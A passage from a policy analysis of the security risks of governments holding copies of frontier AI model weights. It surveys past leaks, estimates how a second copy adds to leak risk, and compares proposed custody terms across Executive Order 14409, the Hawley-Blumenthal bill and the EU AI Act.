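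Isolating a network does not stop people who already have access to it from taking data. In 2016 the FBI searched the home of Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking secret material home for about 20 years, and seized devices holding an estimated 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified. That is enough space for 25 copies of a two-terabyte model. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools. An internal CIA review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives.

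### The developers' record

The known failures at AI developers have been smaller, but some were just as basic. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained details of its technology. In March 2026, a misconfigured website system revealed information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview before its announcement, and Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. In April, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview itself through a contractor's access. Thiergart also cites a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents related to chip design.

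None of these reports describes a theft of frontier weights. But companies may not notice or disclose every breach, and RAND's experts said the public never learns of most attacks by the most capable states. Anthropic accepts that it must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in areas including model theft.

### Does a second copy create a second target?

Giving the government a copy of the weights gives thieves another way to get them. RAND's list of attack methods includes stealing additional, less secure copies. RAND counts two leaks of leading models, and both involved copies the developer had shared. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after the company gave it to researchers, and a Mistral model leaked in 2024 through an employee of an early customer.

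Supporters of a government copy can reply that classified networks are safer than a company's because they are isolated and their users undergo government background checks. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private companies can vet their staff well enough to reach SL5 without government help.

A government copy of the weights adds to the total risk of a leak even if it is more secure than the developer's, because it does not make the developer's copy any safer. Suppose the weights have a 5% chance of leaking from the developer in a given year and a 1% chance of leaking from a classified network. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (0.95 × 0.99), or about 5.95%. If the government deletes its copy after 30 days, the chance falls to about 5.1%. The developer probably already has copies in several data centres, so one more for a month might add little risk.

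A permanent government collection of model weights would be much riskier because one successful attack could expose several developers' models at once. That would also make the collection worth a larger effort to steal. The Office of Personnel Management breach did so much damage partly because the agency had gathered millions of people's files in one place.

The government could reduce the risk more by helping to protect the developer's copy. If the chance of losing it also fell to 1%, the combined risk would be about 2%. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier laboratories as its own responsibility. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked security partnerships between government and developers among their top ten priorities, though some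 of the paper's authors work for a company that sells such security services.

However, developers could not easily move all their work to classified networks. Thiergart warns that security clearances take too long, and foreign engineers generally cannot get them. A classified network therefore suits a short test better than daily development. Hosted testing makes a government copy unnecessary in most cases.

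### Terms for holding weights

A law or agreement could fill many of the gaps by including the terms below. The table compares these terms with Executive Order 14409 (as printed in the Federal Register), the Hawley-Blumenthal bill (as introduced in the U.S. Senate), and the EU AI Act.

| Term | What it would require | Order 14409 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | Named agencies test only for listed risks | Calls for limits on use but does not set them | Materials must be necessary for the testing program | Requests must be strictly necessary |
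| No training or operational use | No agency or contractor trains a model with the weights or uses them for other work | Not specified | No | Not expressly |
| Named custodians | A short list of vetted people answers for the copy | Calls for insider-risk rules but names no one | No | No, but everyone involved must keep secrets |
| Logging | The agency records every use and copy, and the developer can check the record | No | No | No |
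| Deletion with proof | The agency deletes the weights by a fixed date and certifies that it has done so | Limits early access to 30 days but does not require deletion | No | Requires deletion after use but not proof |
| Breach notice | The agency tells the developer within 24 hours of a suspected breach | No | No | No |
| Liability | The government pays for losses from a leak of its copy | No, and the order creates no enforceable rights | No | No, but the EU treaties allow some claims for damage |

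The order's unpublished framework may add the logs and staff limits reported from the August briefings. The confidentiality rules in the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act mainly cover private verifiers, and the reported terms of the American AI Security Act include nothing about leaks.

Deletion is hard to prove, because an empty drive does not rule out other copies. A better method is to give the agency an encrypted file that only approved hardware can unlock, and destroy the keys when the test ends. Gekker and colleagues list tamper-proof hardware for weights among the priorities experts ranked highest, but such hardware still needs development. Testers will also remember some of what they learned. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal valuable techniques, so confidentiality duties should continue after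 the weights are gone.

A breach notice clause could borrow from the companies' own proposals. Anthropic (2026) recommends that a new AI law classify the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Congress could apply the same definition to copies the government holds.

A liability clause also has to address uncertainty about which copy leaked. The developer could slightly alter the weights in the government's copy, without affecting how the model works, so that it could identify the source of a leaked file. A thief might make this mark harder to detect by fine-tuning or compressing the model. The contract could therefore presume that the government was responsible if its logs were incomplete.

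Officials cannot promise unlimited compensation by themselves, because the Antideficiency Act generally forbids agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided. An agency could agree to pay up to a fixed amount that its budget covers, but full compensation for a model worth billions of dollars would probably require a statute.
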